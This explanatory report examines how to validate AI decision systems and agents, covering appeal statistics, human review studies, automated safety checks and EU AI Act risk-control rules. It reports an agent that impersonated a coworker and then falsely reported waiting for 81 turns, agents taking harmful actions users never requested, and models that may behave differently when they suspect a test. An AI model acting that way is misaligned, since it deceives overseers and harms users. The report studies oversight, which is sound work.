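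None of the three requires the organisation to tell people it refuses how often the system is wrong. In the United States, someone refused because of a credit report can also get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. The copy may be more useful than the list of reasons, because it lets them compare the lender's information with their own records.

### Do reasons lead to better appeals?

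It's uncertain whether giving people reasons for a decision leads to more appeals or better ones. The experiments above measured how people used an AI's advice, and none followed people who had been refused something. Reasons could encourage people with a good case to appeal and help others avoid a hopeless appeal. They could also discourage people with a good case, if those people find a confident explanation as persuasive as reviewers do.

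CK's experience shows that a formal right can achieve little by itself. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court that referred her case found that the company's information suggested she was creditworthy, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal. Another Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company hadn't explained the score properly, but the company gave her nothing more, and the enforcing authority accepted this. More than five years later, she was still trying to enforce the ruling, which is more trouble than most people would go to over a €10 phone contract.

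An easy way to respond may matter as much as the reasons for a decision. Once HMRC began giving families a month's notice before suspending Child Benefit, an eligible family could prevent the suspension without understanding how HMRC had matched the data.

Organisations sometimes point to the share of appeals that succeed as a measure of how accurate their decisions are. This reversal rate can be badly misleading, because people who appeal aren't a random sample. Let w be the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and b the share of rightly refused people who do. If every appeal reaches the right result, the reversal rate is:

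wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

This equals w only if a and b are the same. Suppose the benefits agency refuses 3,000 claims a month and 500 of the refusals are wrong, so w is 17%. The table shows what might happen with three kinds of refusal letter.

| Letter | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 20 (4%) | 100 (4%) | 17% |
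| Vague reasons | 100 (20%) | 50 (2%) | 67% |
| Reasons that people can check | 200 (40%) | 25 (1%) | 89% |

The model makes the same 500 mistakes in every row. With the best letters, the agency corrects ten times as many of them as when it gives no reasons, but a newspaper that looked only at the reversal rate would conclude that the agency's decisions had become much worse. Even with the best letters, 300 wrongly refused people never appeal. Appeals also reveal little about wrongful payments, because overpaid people seldom complain.

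The reversal rate in real appeals is also an imperfect measure of how many original decisions were wrong. An official who rereads the same file with the same AI output on the screen may uphold a wrong refusal, which makes the rate too low. A claimant may also win by producing a document that nobody had asked for, even though the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

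The agency could test its letters by sending two versions to randomly chosen groups of refused claimants. Experienced caseworkers would then investigate a random sample of refusals from each group, including those that nobody appealed. The better letter would be the one that got a larger share of the wrong refusals corrected, even if it also led to more appeals.

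## Do these measures work for generative models and AI agents?

In two recent experiments, people supervising AI agents missed most of the planted errors. Tests before release are also a weaker guide to how these systems will behave in use. Automated checks can catch many errors that people miss, but a company that sells such a check reported the best results. A generative model produces open-ended content, such as text or computer code. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching records, editing files and sending messages.

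### What changes when a system takes many steps

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its model with an agent that reads each claim, looks up the claimant's records, works out the payment and writes the letter. A letter can be worded well in many ways, so the agency can't compare the agent's letter with a single correct one. It first has to define success, perhaps as calculating the right amount, inventing no facts and checking every required record. A stricter definition would give the same agent a higher error rate.

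Errors can also carry forward from one step to the next. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, it will fail 18% of 20-step tasks and 63% of 100-step tasks. Real agents sometimes recover, so this calculation overstates their failure rate.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. The mistake that led to the failure typically came about 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the agents had seen or written something that contradicted the mistake before the failure, but they acted on this evidence in only seven of those. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept its false belief.

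Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the latest report would have seen nothing odd.

An AI model annotated the runs in this study. In 59% of the 88 runs that also had human labels, the model placed the start of the error within one step of where the human label did. All the runs were failures, so the study can't show how often agents fail.

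Caseworkers may also have too little time to check an agent's work. If the agent takes 20 actions per claim, a caseworker with 58 seconds per claim has about 3 seconds to check each action. Timing matters too, because some actions are hard to undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person "in the loop" isn't a meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change. For example, a caseworker can correct a letter before the agent sends it, but stopping the agent afterwards won't bring the letter back.

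Finally, updates can make earlier tests obsolete. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed teams that had put agents into use. Some kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break an agent that had worked well.

The same study surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in use or in pilots. Of these agents, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Three-quarters of teams did not use formal benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. These figures show how much organisations depend on human judgement, but they don't measure its quality. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and caution against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

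### How developers supervise software agents

The most detailed account of what this supervision involves comes from Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used coding agents at work. The developers supervised the agents in four ways:

- *Setting limits beforehand.* They wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete.
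- *Planning together.* They drafted a plan with the agent and broke the work into small pieces.
- *Watching it work.* They could read the agent's log as it went along and stop it, but they rarely did.
- *Reviewing afterwards.* They read the code, compared versions and ran tests.

The developers found the code hard to review because there was a lot of it and they hadn't written it. An agent asked to fix one thing might also change others, so the developers felt they had to review everything again. One still read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

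To save time, most developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's output for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces and still save time by using it. But the last shortcut is worrying, because it means people check least when they are least able to notice a mistake. The interviews can't show how many errors got through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the researchers' own employer, a large technology company, and most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who delegate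 longer tasks may have to watch more closely, or may miss more mistakes.

### Confident reviewers who missed hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when code passes its tests but is still wrong. They asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed the supplied tests. In the other two it passed those tests but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

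Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants who missed a defect had usually done some checking. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The table shows how far participants got with the hidden defects in each half of the experiment.

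| What participants did | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

Between the two halves, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Some said this made them suspect a trap, so the improvement may partly reflect the artificial setting. Participants didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted, so an agency that only counted checks would have missed the improvement.

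A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Professional programmers working on their own projects might do better. But they would also have far more code to read, and errors would probably be rarer than in the experiment, where two-thirds of the tasks contained one.

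### How often people approve an agent's requests

An agent can ask for permission before each risky action, so a person can check it before it does any harm. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. The figure was 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026.

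A high approval rate, like a low override rate, is ambiguous, because most of the requests were probably harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they were willing to object, at least when reviewing a whole plan instead of one of many small commands.

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. People may stop reading requests after approving dozens of harmless ones, which would explain the decline.

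The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do damage. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. But even if real users were three times as careful as the testers, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

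### How much human review does a system need?

An organisation that can't review everything needs to know how much review is enough. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of an agent's cases that people must review for the agent and reviewers together to reach a set reliability. In the simplest version, the agent finishes each case and gives a confidence score. The organisation accepts results with scores above a threshold and sends the rest to a person.

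Let c be the share of cases accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and r the share of reviewed cases that are right in the end. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

ca + (1 − c)r

The method has four steps:

1. *Run the agent.* Try it on cases with known answers and record its confidence each time.
2. *Choose a threshold.* Using half of the cases, find the threshold that needs the least review to reach the target, with some margin for error.
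3. *Fix it.* Make no more changes after this point.
4. *Test it on the other half.* The arrangement qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 AI systems that answered questions about 750 sets of patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. With 10,000 cases a month, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

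Another system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave only five confidence levels across all its answers. None of the available thresholds met the target, so it qualified only if people reviewed every case.

The main weakness is that the researchers did not measure r, the share of reviewed cases that end up right, but assumed it was 90%. They state this clearly and recommend reporting the lowest r at which an arrangement would still qualify. The selective review experiment on fact-checking did measure how accurate people were.

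An example shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose the benefits agency accepts 70% of its agent's decisions, of which 80% are right, and its caseworkers review the rest, of which 60% are right. Without review, 74% of all decisions would be right. If 90% of the reviewed cases end up right, the overall figure rises to 83%. But if the caseworkers correct 40% of the wrong decisions and spoil 10% of the right ones, only 70% of the reviewed cases end up right, and the overall figure is 77%. An agency that had assumed 90% would then wrongly believe it had met a target of 80% overall.

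Under this method, an organisation also has to run the tests again after a material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles, because the old results are no longer valid. If it changes only its target, it can recalculate from the old results. An agency whose supplier updates the model every few months would have to pay for new tests regularly.

### Do benchmarks measure the right thing?

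A benchmark is valid if its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues found a validity problem in Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs that researchers use to test methods for identifying which agent caused a failure. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the collection, the model supplier's content filter crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. In 21 of those 25, the benchmark lists a different agent from the one that crashed as the cause of the failure. A method could therefore score well by learning to identify the wrong agent.

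This finding came from a text search, so it doesn't depend on the AI annotator. It covers only one part of one benchmark and can't show how common such faults are, but it is a good reason for a buyer to read some of the individual results behind a score. The paper also cites an audit of similar benchmarks in which simple methods using surface cues did as well as GPT-4.1, much as the pneumonia model could do well by recognising the hospital.

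A benchmark can also check things that may be impossible to check in real use. Some benchmarks for agents inspect the final state of every file and database to decide whether the agent succeeded. An organisation may not have that access to the outside services its agent uses, so it could know the agent's benchmark score and still be unable to tell whether the agent succeeded at a given task.

### Models that recognise tests

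Validation relies on a system behaving in use as it did in testing, but a model that can tell testing from real use might not do so. Dhanorkar and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that agents may behave differently in real use than in evaluations.

A model may behave well in such a test because it usually behaves well or because it suspects it is being tested, and the test alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion improved the model's behaviour, and considering that something might be a test is weaker than believing it is one. The rate of suspicion in real use matters just as much, because a model that was equally suspicious during ordinary work might behave the same way in both settings. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, since written reasoning often leaves out things that affected the answer.

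*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, to monitor in use and to investigate after something goes wrong. It is based partly on interviews with 25 experts.

### What banks are expected to do

US bank regulators haven't yet said how to validate generative models and AI agents. Their guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, excludes both. The regulators expect banks to decide on suitable controls through their general risk management and governance.

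A bank could still apply the guidance's three components voluntarily. Outcomes analysis would be fairly simple for an agent that sorts payments, because the bank soon learns which ones it missorted. It would be harder for a chatbot that explains mortgages, because the bank would have to decide what counts as a misleading answer and find the customers who had received one. Because this is voluntary, banks can choose methods that suit the system, but it is harder for an outsider to tell whether a bank has done enough.

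### Can AI help people review?

The strongest argument for using AI in review is that software doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 13.6%. The check performed equally well in long and short sessions.

The check did less well on real cases. Anthropic tried an earlier version on 52 actions in which its agent had gone beyond what a user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. When it missed an action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as permitted by the user. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

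Under the earlier formula for when review helps, this check's correction rate of 83% and false override rate of 0.4% mean it would make more good changes than bad ones only if more than about one action in 200 was dangerous. But wrongly blocking an action usually just makes the agent retry once, while a dangerous action might delete a company's data. If a dangerous action does 100 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one, the check is worthwhile even when only one action in 20,000 is dangerous.

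Evidence from actual use also favors the automated check over human approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose which to use, so those who kept human approval may have been doing riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

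This kind of check replaces most human approvals, and a person takes over only when the check keeps blocking the agent. That could leave people with fewer and more important decisions, the kind for which human review has the best chance of working. Anthropic's figures don't show how well people handle the cases that reach them.

The main worry is that two reviewers may miss the same errors. Wang and colleagues express this as a product:

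P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on how well it does on the cases the first one misses, which can be much worse than its average. Anthropic gives enough detail to calculate this for its experiment. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

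Two AI systems' mistakes could overlap even more, especially if the systems use the same model or read the same evidence. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, which is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent AI judge could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs by reading the evidence the agents had ignored. That estimate comes from the model that annotated the runs, and nobody reran the agents with such a judge to test it.

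In one study of AI systems that approve payments, every reliable way of fooling them involved a source of evidence that the systems shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the systems' votes blocked 7.4%. For the benefits agency, a second AI that rereads the claim file would probably add little. One that compares the claim with separate tax records has a better chance of catching what the first AI missed, and the agency could check this by testing it on the first AI's known mistakes.

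## How much risk remains when the measures are combined?

Even a sensible combination of measures leaves many errors, and adding human review to a repaired model can undo much of the repair. In the invented benefits agency, fixing the model removes far more errors than checking its decisions. An organisation can't calculate the remaining risk by multiplying the miss rates of its checks, because the checks often fail on the same cases.

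### Fixing the design before adding checks

Manufacturers of medical devices follow an order of preference when they choose controls. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from Britain's national standards body, describes it as follows:

1. *Design the hazard out.* The manufacturer places high-voltage parts where nobody can touch them.
2. *Add protective measures.* If that isn't possible, it adds covers, barriers or alarms.
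3. *Inform and train users.* If the risk is still too high, it supplies warnings, instructions and training.

The later steps depend more on people. Nobody can get a shock from a part they can't reach, but a warning works only if somebody reads and follows it.

The manufacturer must verify that its controls work and haven't created new risks. If the remaining risk is unacceptable and further controls aren't feasible, it can weigh the risk against the device's benefits. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, it must change the device, restrict its use (for example, by excluding vulnerable patients) or abandon it.

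Article 9 of the AI Act lists design, control measures, and information and training in the same sequence. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), published by VDE, a German engineering association that sells advice on the Act, states that the article sets no priority among them. The wording suggests otherwise, since the European Commission's text reserves further controls for risks "that cannot be eliminated". Article 14 likewise directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements. A supplier that could fix a known fault but leaves it for reviewers to catch would have a weak defence under either article.

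The draft standard prEN 18228 is more explicit. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version released for comment in May, has a section called "Hierarchy of risk control", and VDE describes the same three steps as in medical devices. The three measures fit into this order roughly as follows:

- *Validation* leads to a design change if the supplier redesigns the model in response.
- *Human oversight* is a protective measure if the software holds back every refusal until someone approves it. If the supplier only tells staff in the manual to check refusals, it is closer to the last and weakest step.
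- *Explanation* is mostly information for users, although choosing a model that people can read is a design decision.

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One provider could therefore accept a 2% error rate and another 10% for the same kind of system. The draft is right, at least, to cover risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and leave out risks to the organisation itself.

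*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" using a principle from safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This would give regulators grounds to object if a supplier could halve its error rate cheaply but hadn't. Somebody would still have to decide how much a supplier should spend to prevent a wrongful refusal. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date, about eight months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

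### From 1,000 errors to 338

These figures are illustrative. Suppose validation reveals that the agency's model misreads income from several employers, and the supplier redesigns it. Errors fall from 1,000 to 400 per 10,000 decisions. The reviewers still correct 40% of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly change 5% of the right ones.

If reviewers check every decision, they correct 160 errors but turn 480 of the 9,600 right decisions into wrong ones. Errors rise from 400 to 720, which cancels more than half the benefit of the redesign.

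Now suppose the reviewers check only the 1,000 decisions for which the model's output is least certain, and these contain 250 of the 400 errors. They correct 100 errors and wrongly change about 38 correct decisions, leaving about 338 errors.

| Arrangement | Errors left in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Original model, no review | 1,000 |
| Original model, every decision reviewed | 1,050 |
| Redesigned model, no review | 400 |
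| Redesigned model, every decision reviewed | 720 |
| Redesigned model, 1,000 least certain decisions reviewed | 338 |

The redesign accounts for 600 of the 662 errors removed. Of the 338 that remain, 150 are in decisions nobody reviewed, 150 are errors the reviewers missed, and 38 are errors the reviewers introduced.

Selective review helps here because the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well. A random batch of 1,000 decisions would contain only about 40 errors, and reviewing it would raise the total number of errors from 400 to about 432. With these reviewers, a batch of 1,000 must contain at least 112 errors for review to reduce the total.

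A smaller batch also gives reviewers more time. They would check 50 claims a day instead of 500, which would leave nearly ten minutes for each. If they used that time to phone claimants, and this raised their correction rate to 60%, about 288 errors would remain.

Explanations could reduce the number of errors further by helping people appeal. Suppose 170 of the 338 remaining errors are wrongful refusals, the agency sends letters with reasons that people can check, and 40% of the wrongly refused people appeal and win. That corrects 68 more errors and leaves 270. But these corrections come only after people have gone without money.

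Before validation, the agency set error limits of 5% overall and 8% for any large group. A total of 338 errors is a rate of 3.4%, which meets the overall limit. But if 200 of those errors affected the 2,000 self-employed claimants, that group's error rate would be 10%, and the agency would need to reduce it.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose two reviewers each miss 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 36% of errors, because 60% of 60% is 36%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both will miss 60%, and the second reviewer catches nothing new. The general formula for two reviewers with the same miss rate is:

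P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. With m at 60% and ρ at 0.5, both miss 48% of errors. If each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses, ρ is negative and the share that both miss can fall as low as 20%. The formula doesn't count correct decisions that the second reviewer changes to wrong ones.

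Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 30% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 90%. Each reviewer then misses 60% of all errors. If their misses are independent within each group, both reviewers miss 9% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones. Together they miss 45% of all errors, compared with the 36% expected if their misses were independent overall.

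Different kinds of measures can also fail together, for several reasons:

- *An unfaithful explanation.* The model refuses a woman because it wrongly assumes that her former husband still lives with her, but the explanation mentions her savings. The reviewer confirms the savings figure, approves the refusal and never opens the household record. A second reviewer who reads the same explanation may do likewise.
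- *The same past mistakes.* If the model learned from caseworkers who wrongly refused self-employed people, reviewers whom those caseworkers trained may see nothing wrong with its refusals.
- *The same confidence score.* Under selective review, an error that the model is confident about never reaches a person. If drift makes the model overconfident, it therefore weakens the model and the human check at once.
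- *The same pressure.* A manager who wants a quick launch may rush the validators and later the reviewers.

Article 9 requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements may interact when applied together, but it doesn't require them to measure how often safeguards fail together. Article 14 requires two people to check some biometric matches separately, but even then both may misjudge the same blurred photograph.

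The agency can avoid guessing at ρ by putting known errors through the whole process. If 45 out of 100 errors get past every check, its best estimate of the combined miss rate is 45%, whatever the separate rates imply. The 100 would need to include errors that the model is confident about.

### Green's case for oversight by institutions

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm beyond the errors that reviewers miss. Such rules make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use, and they shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

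One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors, bias and due process, but allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score serves no purpose if it can't change a sentence, and raises all the court's concerns again if it can.

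Green illustrates the shift in blame with the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed the police officers, and so did the police chief, who called it "a horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they decided to introduce the system.

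His alternative is "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. In a written report, it would have to show that:

- the use doesn't cross a "red line", as Green believes police facial recognition does;
- the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests;
- people can oversee the algorithm effectively, according to experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it;
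- the agency has a plan to keep monitoring how staff use it.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a local model for this, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public discussion. The table summarises how he would divide decisions between people and algorithms.

| | Little need for human discretion | Great need for human discretion |
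|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes all or most decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They call the evidence mixed, since people have caught errors in some systems and researchers are learning which designs help. In one design, the software proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This has improved accuracy in some tasks.

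They argue that oversight reduces risk when the reviewer has the power to change the outcome, knows enough to see what needs changing, has control over their own actions, and intends to reduce the risk. The benefits agency could use these four conditions to diagnose a failure. For example, a caseworker with 58 seconds per claim may have the power to override but not know what needs changing, while one whose bonus depends on speed may not intend to reduce the risk.

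These conditions help explain why oversight fails, but they don't show how often real organisations meet them, so they don't provide the evidence Green demands. Later research, notably the Colorado child-protection trial and the fact-checking experiment with selective review, has strengthened the case for some forms of oversight. Both studies measured how people and an algorithm performed together, much as Green wants agencies to do. Green also considers it an open question how far better design could improve oversight, so he disagrees with Sterz and colleagues less than it first appears.

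Green also argues that if a use of an algorithm is unjust, better reviewers can't make it just by catching the algorithm's errors, and their corrections may make it harder for critics to stop.

One practical objection to Green's proposal is that it would delay useful systems. If caseworkers would make 1,500 errors a month without a model and 338 under the new arrangement, spending a year on experiments and public review would allow nearly 14,000 avoidable errors. A public meeting may also be a poor place to judge a false override rate. But if the agency behind Robodebt had been required to publish its evidence first, it might have struggled to defend averaging annual income. Green's burden of proof makes most sense for systems that could do serious harm before anyone stops them.

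### When people should keep the decision

An organisation can also decide not to automate, or to automate only some decisions. Suppose the agency's caseworkers get 15% of all claims wrong. The original model gets 10% wrong overall, but 30% of the 2,000 self-employed claims.

If caseworkers decided those claims and made errors at their usual rate, they would get 300 wrong. The model would make 400 errors on the other 8,000, so the total would fall from 1,000 to 700 without redesigning the model. Self-employed claims may be harder than average for people too, but this arrangement reduces errors as long as caseworkers get fewer than 30% of them wrong. It is similar to a manufacturer restricting how a device is used, and its main drawback is that it takes caseworkers' time.

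Error rates are less useful for decisions that require weighing competing aims, such as whether a family's circumstances justify an emergency grant. Two careful caseworkers may disagree without either being wrong. Green would leave such decisions to people unless research showed that an algorithm improved them. He also points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes. It could simplify its forms or hire more caseworkers.

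### Does certification reduce incidents?

The studies described above don't establish whether certification or auditing reduces AI incidents, because none of them compares incidents before and after either measure, or between certified organisations and similar uncertified ones. The studies of medical device recalls come closest, but they compare devices with and without reported clinical studies, and the link between reported clinical studies and recalls was uncertain.

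Comparing recorded incidents at certified and uncertified organisations could mislead in either direction. Careful organisations may be more likely to seek certification, which would make certificates look more effective than they are. Certification may also lead organisations to record more of their incidents, which would make certificates look less effective. Suppose a company has 20 incidents a year and records a quarter of them, or five. After certification it has 12 but records three-quarters, or nine. Its recorded incidents have nearly doubled although its actual incidents have fallen by 40%. Researchers could avoid this problem by having independent investigators check random samples of decisions at both kinds of organisation, preferably starting before any of them sought a certificate.
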